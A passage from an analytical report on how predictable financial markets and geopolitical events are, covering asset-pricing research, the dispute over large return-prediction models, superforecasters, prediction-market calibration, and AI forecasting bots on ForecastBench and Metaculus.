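As more traders buy the information, the price reveals more of it and the advantage of having bought it shrinks. This continues until the informed traders' advantage only just covers the cost. As long as some traders still choose not to pay, the balance is at

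(squared error of a forecast from the price) / (squared error of a forecast from research) = exp(2ac),

where a is the traders' aversion to risk. If ac is 0.05, the forecast from the price has 10.5% more squared error than the forecast from research. If AI makes the research ten times cheaper, the gap falls to 1.0%. Cheap intelligence makes prices more accurate and leaves less for any one trader to gain.

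Better research at the same cost leaves this ratio unchanged, so traders who rely on the price gain by the same proportion as those who pay for research. Grossman and Stiglitz also found that as the information becomes nearly perfect, the share of traders who buy it falls towards zero, because a few very well informed traders trade so heavily on it that everyone else can infer it from the price.

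The model assumes that each trader is too small to affect the price. A single firm with a far better AI than anyone else could trade slowly to hide what it knew, and might keep much more of the gain.

### What a fraction of one percent is worth

The remaining predictability is small. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) tested many methods on nearly 30,000 US stocks from 1957 to 2016. Their best neural network had an R² of about 0.4% for individual stocks' monthly returns in years outside its training data. A linear model with three well-known predictors reached 0.16%, so the network more than doubled the explained variation but left over 99% unexplained.

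Such forecasts can still be worth a lot of money. Campbell and Thompson (2008) showed why in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, using the example of an investor who divides money between the stock market and a safe asset. The result depends on the Sharpe ratio S, the average return above the safe interest rate divided by the standard deviation of that return.

The investor puts more into shares when the expected return is higher, in proportion to the expected return divided by its variance. The average gain is therefore proportional to the average square of the expected return. A forecast that is sometimes high and sometimes low has a larger average square than a constant forecast with the same mean. Measured in units of the return's variance, the average square rises from S² to S² + R², while the variance left over falls from 1 to 1 − R². So the investor's average gain is proportional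 to

S² without the forecast, and (S² + R²)/(1 − R²) with it.

For US shares from 1871 to 2005, the monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.108, so S² was about 0.0117. One of the better predictors, which compares share prices with ten years of company earnings, had a monthly R² of 0.43%. The investor's average gain then rises from 0.0117 to about 0.0160 in these units, an increase of 37%. (Campbell and Thompson use a slightly simpler formula and get 36%.)

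Part of that increase comes from taking more risk. The investor's typical risk rises by 17%, and so does the return per unit of risk. Together, these raise the return by about 37%, since 1.17 × 1.17 is about 1.37. The table repeats the calculation for other values of R².

| Monthly R² | Increase in average gain | Increase in return per unit of risk | Yearly Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 0.37 |
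| 0.1% | 9% | 4% | 0.39 |
| 0.43% | 37% | 17% | 0.44 |
| 1% | 88% | 37% | 0.51 |
| 2% | 177% | 66% | 0.62 |

These figures leave out trading costs and borrowing limits, which can matter a great deal. The R² of 0.4% that Gu and colleagues found doesn't belong in this table because it applies to individual stocks. It may be worth more than the same R² for the whole market, since an investor can spread bets over thousands of stocks. When Gu and colleagues used their neural networks to time investments in the S&P 500, the annualized Sharpe ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.77.

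The same arithmetic is a reason to distrust claims of high predictability. Campbell and Thompson warn that regressions with a high R² "would be too profitable to believe". If someone reports a monthly R² of 10% for the stock market but hasn't become rich by trading on it, it is natural to doubt the result.

### The dispute over very large models

Forecasters with little data usually keep their models small, because a model with many parameters can fit the noise in past returns. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argued for larger models in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*. They proved, under their assumptions, that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations. They also reported that the larger models performed better in tests on the US market.

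Their most surprising result came from a model trained on only 12 months of data at a time. It turned 15 variables, such as interest rates and dividend yields, into 12,000 random combinations. Economists had assumed that learning anything useful from these variables would take decades of data, because most of them change slowly and returns are very noisy.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, found a much simpler explanation. When a regression has more predictors than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in those months. The weights depend on how closely each past month resembles the present one. In this model, the similarity between two months is roughly

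exp(−2d²),

where d is the distance between their values of the 15 variables. Because the variables change slowly, the most recent months are usually the most similar, so their returns count most. The model therefore bets that recent gains or losses will continue, a strategy known as momentum. If a turbulent period increases d from 0.5 to 1, the similarity drops from 0.61 to 0.14, and the model makes smaller bets. Momentum with smaller bets in turbulent times happened to work well in the historical data.

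Nagel tested this explanation by altering the returns so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but this one kept betting on momentum and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables but kept their slow movement and changing volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same abnormal returns as before.

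Other researchers have challenged different parts of the result. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected that the reported Sharpe ratios were averages over 1,000 random versions of the model, which no investor could have achieved. Daniel Buncic found that averaging the forecasts of those versions before scoring them eliminated the advantage of larger models. Kelly and Malamud replied that averaging many small models in effect creates a large one. Fallahgoul's *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (2025) derives minimum amounts of data for reliable learning. Nagel reads it as showing that 12 months is far too little to learn a complex pattern.

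Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, compared large models of this type with a forecast of zero every month. Under fairly general assumptions, a large model can beat the zero forecast, but only with enough shrinkage (pulling its estimates towards zero). Weaker signals require more shrinkage. If the relationship between the predictors and returns changes after training, the signal has to be stronger for the model to beat the zero forecast at all. When the signal is weaker in the new data than in the training data, adding features increases the resulting distortion.

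Nagel's tests are convincing, and the 12-month result now looks like a lucky strategy rather than a discovery about learning. The tests do not show that large models are useless with decades of data or thousands of stocks. The network Gu and colleagues used had far more data to learn from.

### Limits to learning

Forecasters can learn little from even a century of monthly returns. With T months of data, the estimated effect of a predictor whose true explanatory power is R² will typically be about √(T·R²) times its standard error. A ratio of 2 is a common threshold for telling an effect from luck. Reaching it takes about 930 months, or 78 years, if R² is 0.43%, and 333 years if R² is 0.1%. Even for the stronger predictor, twelve months of data give a ratio of only 0.23.

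The term "limits to learning" refers to this gap between the pattern that exists and what anyone can learn from the available data. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, try to measure it. They start from the fact that a large model fits some of the noise in its training data, which adds error to its later forecasts. They can calculate this extra error from the predictors alone. Call it L, as a fraction of the irreducible error. Then

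true R² ≥ (measured R² + L)/(1 + L).

Suppose L is 0.5. If returns were pure noise, the model should have 50% more squared error than a forecast of zero, which is an R² of −0.5. If its measured R² is −0.2, it does worse than a forecast of zero but better than it would on pure noise. The formula gives (−0.2 + 0.5)/1.5 = 0.20, so someone who knows the true pattern could predict at least 20% of the variation.

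Chen and colleagues trained models on US data from 1933 to 1989 and tested them on data from 1990 to 2024. They removed the part of each variable that its previous value predicts. The table gives the lower bounds from two versions of the method and the best R² their nonlinear models achieved.

| Variable | Lower bounds on true R² | Best R² achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Stock market return | 9% and 19% | 2% |
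| Ratio of dividends to share prices | 24% and 33% | 2% |
| Treasury bill rate | 10% and 0% | 10% |
| Extra yield on riskier corporate bonds | 27% and 4% | 14% |
| Ratio of dividends to earnings | 67% and 41% | 42% |
| Inflation | 0% and 0% | 0% |

Across all 14 variables, the first version's bounds had a correlation of 0.80 with the best R² achieved, which suggests that the method detects something real. The most predictable variable is the ratio of dividends to earnings, the only one that Chen and colleagues single out as involving no market prices or returns. This is consistent with trading removing predictability from prices.

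The stock market figures deserve more caution. An investor who knew a pattern with a monthly R² of 19% could have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.7, compared with 0.37 for holding shares. The method also assumes that the noise has the same variance in the training and test years. If L were 5 and the noise had 24% less variance in training than in testing, the formula would give a true R² of 20% for pure noise. Chen and colleagues rescaled the data by recent volatility to avoid this, and the method worked in their simulations, but real markets may have changed in ways the simulations did not include. They also reported the highest bound from many model sizes, which makes a high value by luck more likely. Kelly works for AQR, an investment firm, and Malamud consults for it.

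If the hidden pattern does exist, the difficulty of learning it would explain why competition hasn't removed it, since traders can't exploit a pattern they can't find. As with predicting children's grades, a superhuman intelligence with the same data would need prior knowledge to make up for the shortage of data. Here it would need to know enough economics to rule out most of the possible patterns.

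Campbell and Thompson provide a small example of knowledge replacing data. When they used past data to estimate how valuation ratios such as dividends to prices affected returns, monthly R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. When they instead fixed those effects in advance, using a textbook formula for the value of a growing stream of dividends, the range rose to between 0.24% and 0.97%. In the early 1930s, for instance, the data alone implied that cheap shares would do badly, which an investor who knew some theory would have ignored.

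### What happens when others learn the pattern

Academic journals provide a natural test of the effect of competition, because publication makes a pattern known to every investor at once. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns. They compared the returns from trading on each variable during the original study's sample period, between the end of that period and publication, and after publication.

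Returns were 26% lower than in the original study in the middle period before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 10% a year in the original study would earn 7.4% and then 4.2%. McLean and Pontiff treat the first drop as the most that luck and selective reporting could explain, since the public did not yet know about the pattern. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points of the decline to investors who read the research and traded on it.

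Publication did not remove the patterns entirely. More of the return remained in shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument because patterns in those shares cost more to exploit. Some of the remaining return may also be compensation for risk.

The same process may be happening faster with language models. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked language models whether news headlines were good or bad for the companies involved. The headlines came from after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorized what happened next. GPT-4's answers predicted how prices continued to move after their first reaction to the news, especially for small companies and bad news. Larger models generally did better.

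The profits from this strategy fell as more people adopted language models. Competition would produce such a decline, but this one spans only a few years, and other changes in the market could have contributed. Prices had been slow to respond to some news because people needed time to read and judge thousands of headlines. Once many traders can use AI to do this in seconds, the delay disappears, along with the profit from exploiting it, and the market becomes harder to beat.

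### Being first and having what everyone has

Companies that sell AI forecasts have reported large profits. In July 2026, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the founder of the startup Preseen claimed its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Another company, FutureSearch, claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander believes both claims but acknowledges that the second result could be luck.

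Alexander's account cites no public trading record for either claim, and founders whose AI lost money are less likely to talk about it at a conference. Preseen's AI beat every human in a finance forecasting tournament run by Metaculus, which is some outside evidence of its ability, but one tournament can't show how large or lasting the advantage is.

Even if the Kalshi claim is true, the opportunity it describes has mostly gone. A gain from $35 to $2 million is about 57,000-fold, and repeating it would turn the $2 million into more than $100 billion. Alexander asked the founder whether this was possible. The founder said no, because the AI had already taken the easy money and rivals with similar AIs were competing for the rest. Alexander adds that someone who finds a mistaken price on a prediction market can often bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can search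 hundreds of markets a week for such mistakes, but it can correct each one only once.

Each firm gains less from an ability as more firms acquire it. Suppose pricing mistakes worth $1 million a year are available to any firm with a certain AI, which costs $80,000 a year to run. The first firm to use it makes a profit of $920,000. If ten firms use it and split the gains equally, each collects $100,000 and keeps $20,000 after costs. Firms have a reason to enter until there are twelve, each making about $3,000. Together they spend $960,000 a year to collect $1 million. High-speed traders have long competed in a similar way to act a fraction of a second before one another.

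The twelve firms still make prices more accurate, which lets everyone who uses those prices make better decisions. But this benefit may be small. A trader can profit greatly from correcting a share price a minute earlier without helping any company decide whether to build a factory. Trading profits are therefore a poor measure of what better forecasts are worth to society, and can overstate or understate it.

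### The present horizon and the headroom

How far ahead markets can be predicted depends on the information used. The advantage from reading news quickly may last for minutes or days, while the level of share prices relative to earnings becomes more informative over longer periods. Campbell and Thompson report an R² of 7.9% for yearly returns, using nearly the same predictor that gave 0.43% for monthly ones. Most of this increase comes from adding up monthly returns. If the expected monthly return stays the same for twelve months, the variance of the predictable part grows 144-fold, while the variance of independent monthly noise grows only twelvefold. R² should therefore be about twelve times larger, or roughly 5%. The higher R² doesn't make the forecast easier to verify, because a century of data provides only 100 separate yearly returns, compared with 1,200 monthly ones.

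Larger models have clearly helped forecast individual stocks, where there are many observations, but whether they help forecast the whole market is still disputed. More computing power also makes it easier to read news and search many markets. More data could help a great deal, but the market produces only twelve new monthly returns a year. Chen and colleagues note that the error of large machine-learning systems often falls with roughly the 0.1 power of the amount of data. At that rate, halving the error takes 1,024 times as much data, compared with four times under the classical square-root rule. New kinds of data, such as satellite images of shops' car parks, can be profitable until rivals buy them too.

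The estimates by Chen and colleagues are the most direct evidence that market returns could be forecast better. If they are right, forecasters achieve an R² of 1–2% where at least 9% is possible in principle. The method's weaknesses make this evidence suggestive at best, and the estimates don't show that anyone could learn the missing pattern from existing data.

A trader with much better forecasts than everyone else could become extremely rich, even if the stock market looks almost unpredictable today. The record of published patterns suggests that the trader would lose much of that advantage once competitors had similar forecasts. A superhuman AI's trading profits would therefore depend heavily on how long its owner was the only one with such an AI.

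## Geopolitics: expert judgment, crowds and AI forecasters

People who forecast wars, treaties and coups have far fewer comparable cases to learn from than traders, who can test a forecasting method on thousands of past prices. For a long time, almost nobody checked how often geopolitical forecasters were right.

### From experts to superforecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began checking experts' forecasts in the 1980s. He was struck by how much respected analysts disagreed about the course of the cold war, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether a country's military spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

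Someone who gave each answer an equal chance would have done almost as well as the experts. The experts were slightly better at separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones but worse calibrated. Simple statistical methods that extended past trends beat the experts. Popular accounts sometimes exaggerate the result. Advisor Perspectives (2026), for instance, says that dart-throwing monkeys easily beat prominent experts, when the average expert roughly matched them. Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

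Tetlock then helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which won the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast about 500 questions, most of which closed within a year. Each year the project picked the top 2% as superforecasters and put them in teams. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the other volunteers were 100 days ahead.

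This difference is much larger than we would expect if chaos were the main obstacle. Under the chaos formula, a forecaster whose starting error is 1% of the tolerable error would have to cut that starting error 10,000-fold to triple the forecast horizon. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, since they mostly read the same public news as everyone else. Mistakes and limited effort evidently held ordinary volunteers back. The comparison is imperfect because the longer-range forecasts could come only from questions that stayed open for at least 300 days, and those may have differed in difficulty.

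Some variables in world politics change so slowly that they might be predictable decades ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) evaluated forecasts of two of them. In 1988 and 1997, experts had estimated the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Expertise can therefore improve very long-range forecasts on some questions, perhaps because a country's enemies and its nuclear industry tend to last. The study doesn't show that anyone could forecast a particular war or coup 25 years ahead.

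### Why scores at different horizons are hard to compare

Questions with different time horizons often differ in difficulty. On rare events, anyone who states the low base rate gets a good Brier score without knowing anything else.

Rethink Priorities, a research organization, ran into this problem with 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where hobbyists record forecasts on any subject.

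| Time until the answer | Predictions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 |

These people scored better five years ahead than one year ahead, probably because the long-range questions were easier. Suppose 40% of the events in a short-range set of questions happen, but only 10% of those in a long-range set. A forecaster who always gives the base rate would get a Brier score of 0.24 on the first set and 0.09 on the second. One who scores 0.16 on the first and 0.14 on the second has a skill of 0.33 relative to the base rate on the short-range set and a negative skill on the long-range set, even though the Brier score improved.

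In the long-range predictions, things also consistently happened less often than people expected. Rethink Priorities fitted a correction to half the data from the more active users. It turned a stated 80% into 74% for predictions under a year ahead, but into 58% for predictions more than five years ahead. The corrected long-range forecasts were still not well calibrated on the other half, so the correction is not reliable enough to apply mechanically. On Metaculus, where moderators check the questions, the crowd's scores did get worse with distance, from 0.151 at under a year to about 0.17 at longer range.

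The best way around the problem is to follow the same questions over time or, as conflict researchers do, to ask the same question about every country every month.

### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

ViEWS, a conflict early-warning project at Uppsala University, has run two public competitions. *United they stand* (Vesco, Hegre and colleagues, 2022) describes the first, in which teams forecast how deaths from fighting that involved a government would change across Africa. The forecasts covered each month from October 2020 to March 2021, two to seven months ahead.

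The organizers measured change as the difference in ln(deaths + 1). On this scale, a rise from no deaths to 20 is a change of 3.0, while a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 is only 0.1. The scale therefore rewards forecasters for spotting new conflicts, which is extremely difficult because countries at peace usually stay at peace, so a forecast of no change is right most of the time. Combining models reliably improved accuracy, as it did for epidemics. An average of the teams' models, weighted by their contributions, was more accurate than the typical individual model.

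Entrants in the second competition, which covered July 2024 to June 2025, gave probabilities instead of single numbers. If a country has a 90% chance of no deaths next month and a 10% chance of 1,000, the single number with the lowest expected squared error is 100. That forecast is certain to be wrong, and it hides the 10% chance of 1,000 deaths, which a relief agency needs to know about.

Prediction markets seem to do better than conflict models such as ViEWS where the two overlap. Decker compared market prices on geopolitical questions with forecasts derived from ViEWS and found the markets more accurate. This is unsurprising, since traders can read both the ViEWS forecasts and the latest news. But markets exist only for conflicts that enough people want to bet on, while a model covers every country.

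### A million collective forecasts

In the journal PNAS, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (2026) published the largest study of crowd forecasts so far. They analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve domains and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main finding that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

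The crowds were less reliable on some of the most important subjects. They overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос*, 2026). The overestimation resembles the bias on PredictionBook. People tend to write questions about dramatic possibilities, such as an invasion by June, and most of those don't happen. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) also found that calibration differs between domains, based on 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket.

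Correcting such biases would help only slightly. If a market's forecast is 30% for each of a group of events, and 20% of them happen, the error adds 0.01 to its Brier score on those events.

Good calibration is weak evidence of how much more accurate forecasts could be, as the comparison of rain forecasters at the start of the report showed. A diplomat who knows the negotiators might forecast ceasefires far more accurately than a well-calibrated crowd, and the crowd's calibration would be the same whether or not such a diplomat existed.

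NEWSru.co.il also reports that the crowds were well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. Their accuracy kept improving, mainly because they got better at telling which events would happen. An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from the early calibration that the future "may be statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed." That goes too far, because a forecaster who always gives the base rate is calibrated however far off the event is. The published abstract claims only that the forecasts contain meaningful information.

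### AI systems on ForecastBench

Tests that score forecasters on the same scale are better evidence of how much room is left for improvement, because if an AI clearly beats the best people, those people were below the limit. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark.

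Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases, including economic statistics and records of armed conflict, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it were as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figures for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14–16%. Failing to detect a difference does not show that none exists, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

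Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores date from July 2024. The company, which grew out of Tetlock's project, sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute collected the superforecasters' forecasts only once and has since compared them with those of successively newer AI systems that answered different questions, adjusting statistically for difficulty. It accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for the fall of 2026.

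The superforecasters also worked under unusual conditions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they faced many questions under severe time pressure and did not work in teams. About eight people answered each question on average, compared with 16 or more on even a basic commercial project. The parity result therefore compares AI with hurried individuals whose forecasts the institute combined, not with a superforecasting team that can argue and update for weeks.

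### Did any system beat the market?

On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems can see the market price, as the superforecasters could. Some models copy it. The forecasts of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it received. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much a system gains by copying. ForecastBench reports an index equal to 100·(1 − √Brier score), so always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The last column converts each index back into a Brier score.

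| Forecaster | Index on market questions | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language models, no price shown | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Plain language models, price shown | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Basic language models that did not see the market price forecast barely better than chance. With the price they did far better, but copying it exactly would have scored higher still. A high score on these questions can therefore come almost entirely from the crowd's forecast.

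Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were clearly worse, and none was clearly better once the analysis allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. If the 90 or so entries that might have matched the market had all been exactly as good, chance alone would have produced about two such results.

The verdict on those two may be slightly harsh. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so they were not just the luckiest of 527. Tested on their own, both beat the market by more than chance would easily explain. The superforecasters' Brier score on their 57 questions was 0.083, 17% lower than the market's 0.100. The tests also used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. That is a fair standard for systems that can search the latest news,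 but it is harder to match than the price they could copy from the prompt. Across 3,175 questions, the market's own Brier score improved from 0.084 to 0.077 over those ten days.

In a smaller test of whether AI could improve on a market, the Financial Times compared an AI system, market prices and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market but did not beat it, and its explanations for two of the forecasts showed that it had relied partly on market prices. The superforecasters have beaten the market on such decisions. Before the September 2025 rate cut, for example, they held the probability of a cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. One correct forecast is weak evidence, but the test illustrates the difference between summarizing the crowd's view and improving on it.

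### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids relying on an old human baseline by having people and AI systems forecast the same new questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Each season, it combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another.

On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. A score of −20 means that where the professionals gave the outcome 60%, the bots typically gave it about 49%. The table combines the series Wilson reported with 95% ranges from Metaculus. The last range is a rough calculation from the published significance test.

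| Season | Bots' score against professionals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The bots showed no sign of catching up during the first year, even though the models behind them improved a great deal. Within another year they had almost closed the gap, so extrapolating from the first four seasons would have produced a badly wrong forecast.

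Individual professionals are harder to match than the team scores suggest. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, and in the summer four did. The professionals also outscored the bot team on 64% of the spring questions, but Metaculus found that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots did better than the professionals on 21 questions with numerical answers and worse on 63 yes-or-no questions and nine multiple-choice ones, though these samples are too small to establish a pattern.

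Open competitions show similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) says he wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, and de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had changed his mind.

### Slowing at the human level or passing through it

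The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the spring of 2026, and then only one point by the summer, which left them just below the professionals. The small last gain is weak evidence of a plateau, because a change between the last two seasons would have had to be about seven points to be distinguishable from chance variation in the questions. The bots' forecasting could have improved considerably, or got slightly worse, between those seasons.

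Progress in AI forecasting may slow somewhat. A system can improve quickly by learning what the crowd thinks, but once it matches the crowd, it has to find things the crowd has missed. Human forecasters now use AI too, which raises the standard. Good Judgment says it uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to writing reports, always with people involved.

But the way these systems learn doesn't limit them to the human level, because they can learn from what happened instead of from what people predicted. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a fairly small model on resolved prediction-market questions. The model matched or beat OpenAI's much more expensive o1 in accuracy and was far better calibrated. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used software to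 write training questions from daily news, and its 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger commercial ones.

Both studies show that training on outcomes can let a smaller model match a much larger one. Neither shows how much further such training can go, because the larger models were well below the best human forecasters at the time. Outcomes are also a noisy training signal. It takes about 100 resolved questions to distinguish events with a 60% chance from events with a 50% chance, and a system that has to learn different lessons about coups, elections and treaties needs many more. Generating questions from old news provides more of them, but only about events that have already happened, and a model may know more about those events than a forecaster did at the time.

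Accuracy also depends on scaffolding, the software that guides a model through research and combines its forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Alexander similarly puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialized systems. But Metaculus says clever prompting can't lift a weaker model to the level of the best ones.

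Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events is still unsettled, and no one appears to have settled a public bet on it. The results so far are ties, which the prediction allows, and they come from question sets that mix elections and wars with subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to go public. A fair test would need several hundred new geopolitical questions and a better-equipped human team than the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The bots' rapid progress makes the prediction look much less likely to hold than it did in April 2025, when the professionals were winning easily.

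### Conditional questions, causes and AI itself

Forecasters usually answer questions like "Will this ceasefire hold until June?" Governments more often want to know what would happen if they took some action, such as sending peacekeepers. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on conditional questions about a year ago and found that it did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters in November 2026, but did not want to guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

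Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead, because the condition may be a sign of something else that affects the outcome. Suppose half of all ceasefires are fragile and peacekeepers cut the risk of collapse by ten percentage points in every case.

| | Share that receive peacekeepers | Risk of collapse with peacekeepers | Risk without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile ceasefires | 80% | 50% | 60% |
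| Solid ceasefires | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| All ceasefires | 50% | 42% | 28% |

A forecaster who knows only that peacekeepers have arrived should raise the estimated risk that the ceasefire will collapse, because their arrival suggests that it is fragile. A minister who treated the bottom row as advice would not send peacekeepers, which would make every ceasefire less secure.

The remedy is to make a separate forecast for each kind of ceasefire, as in the first two rows. Real cases involve many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations. No team of people would make that many forecasts, but an AI could easily. The forecasts would be hard to check, because we never see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on many times. Success there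 would show that AI can tell causes from signs in a world with fixed rules, but it would be weaker evidence about real governments.

Forecasters also do poorly on AI progress. Alexander notes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did so in September. That miss alone is weak evidence of bad forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, though they partly share a cause, because forecasters who expect slow progress will be wrong about mathematics, programming and investment all at once.

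Forecasting also requires someone to think of the question. An analyst who asked in 2021 whether Russia would invade Ukraine had already done part of the work of forecasting the invasion. In trial runs, Good Judgment found that AI wrote questions that were ambiguous or relied on data that didn't exist.

### The present horizon and the headroom

Good forecasters have clear skill on political questions up to about a year ahead. Tetlock's experts had little skill left at five years, although knowledge of slowly changing matters such as nuclear proliferation can help for longer. AI forecasters have been tested over much shorter periods. Metaculus's spring questions all closed within about five months, and the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly its shortest-range ones.

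Extra money in prediction markets has done little to improve their accuracy in the short run. Decker estimated its effect by tracking traders on Polymarket who won bets and then put their winnings into other markets on subjects they already followed. Since winning was partly luck, the extra money arrived more or less at random. It did not change prices, so it did not make them more accurate. Decker thinks larger markets may still improve accuracy over time by encouraging people to build better forecasting methods.

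Adding forecasters also stops helping quickly, and the 274-bot team did poorly. In the spring tournament, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2. Wider research may help more. Winning bots used about 1.7 information sources on average and the others used 1.0, though the winners probably differed in other ways too. The benefit of practice is also unclear. PredictionBook users with more than 100 predictions scored 0.153 and those with one scored 0.245. But the frequent users scored no better on their last 50 predictions than on their first 50, so much of the difference may be because better forecasters are more likely to keep forecasting.

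The evidence of room for improvement is strongest for forecasts by ordinary people and crowds. Superforecasters beat both by a good margin in their tournament, and probably beat the markets on ForecastBench as well. If Cassi's lead over the market is real and its questions were of average difficulty, its squared error was about 29% lower than the market's, so market forecasts could be improved by at least that much. Most of the possible improvement is probably on a minority of questions, because half of ForecastBench's market questions had prices within five points of 0 or 100%, where even a perfect forecaster could gain little.

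No one yet knows how far the best forecasters are from the limit of predictability. A tie between people and AI could mean that both are close to the limit or that both are missing the same things. A lasting AI lead would show that people are not close to it. For long-range forecasts, that test is years away, because no one can score a five-year forecast made today until the end of 2031.

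## What small and short-range gains in accuracy are worth

Even if AI becomes only slightly better than the best human forecasters, the benefit could still be large for someone who uses that small gain in accuracy thousands of times or against a rival. The gain can also be worth nothing if nobody would act differently because of it.

### A four-point edge, step by step

The lowest of Alexander's three estimates for the best possible AI was a forecaster that gives 54%, on average, to events that happen when a strong prediction market says 50%. To see what this is worth, let f be the forecaster's probability for an event, m the average of all the forecasts and V their variance. If the forecaster is calibrated, an event with forecast f happens with probability f, so the events that happen come more often from the high forecasts. The average forecast for those events is

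(average of f²)/(average of f) = (m² + V)/m.

If the average forecast is 50%, like the market's, this becomes 0.5 + 2V. Setting it equal to 0.54 gives V = 0.02. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.02, or 0.14, so the forecasts are typically about 14 points from the market price, near 64% or 36%.

Now suppose the forecaster bets. A contract that costs 50 cents pays $1 if the event happens. The Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, gives the share of the stake to bet for the fastest long-run growth. At these odds the share is 2f − 1, or 28% when f is 64%. A win multiplies the stake by 1.28 and a loss multiplies it by 0.72. The average growth, in logarithms, is

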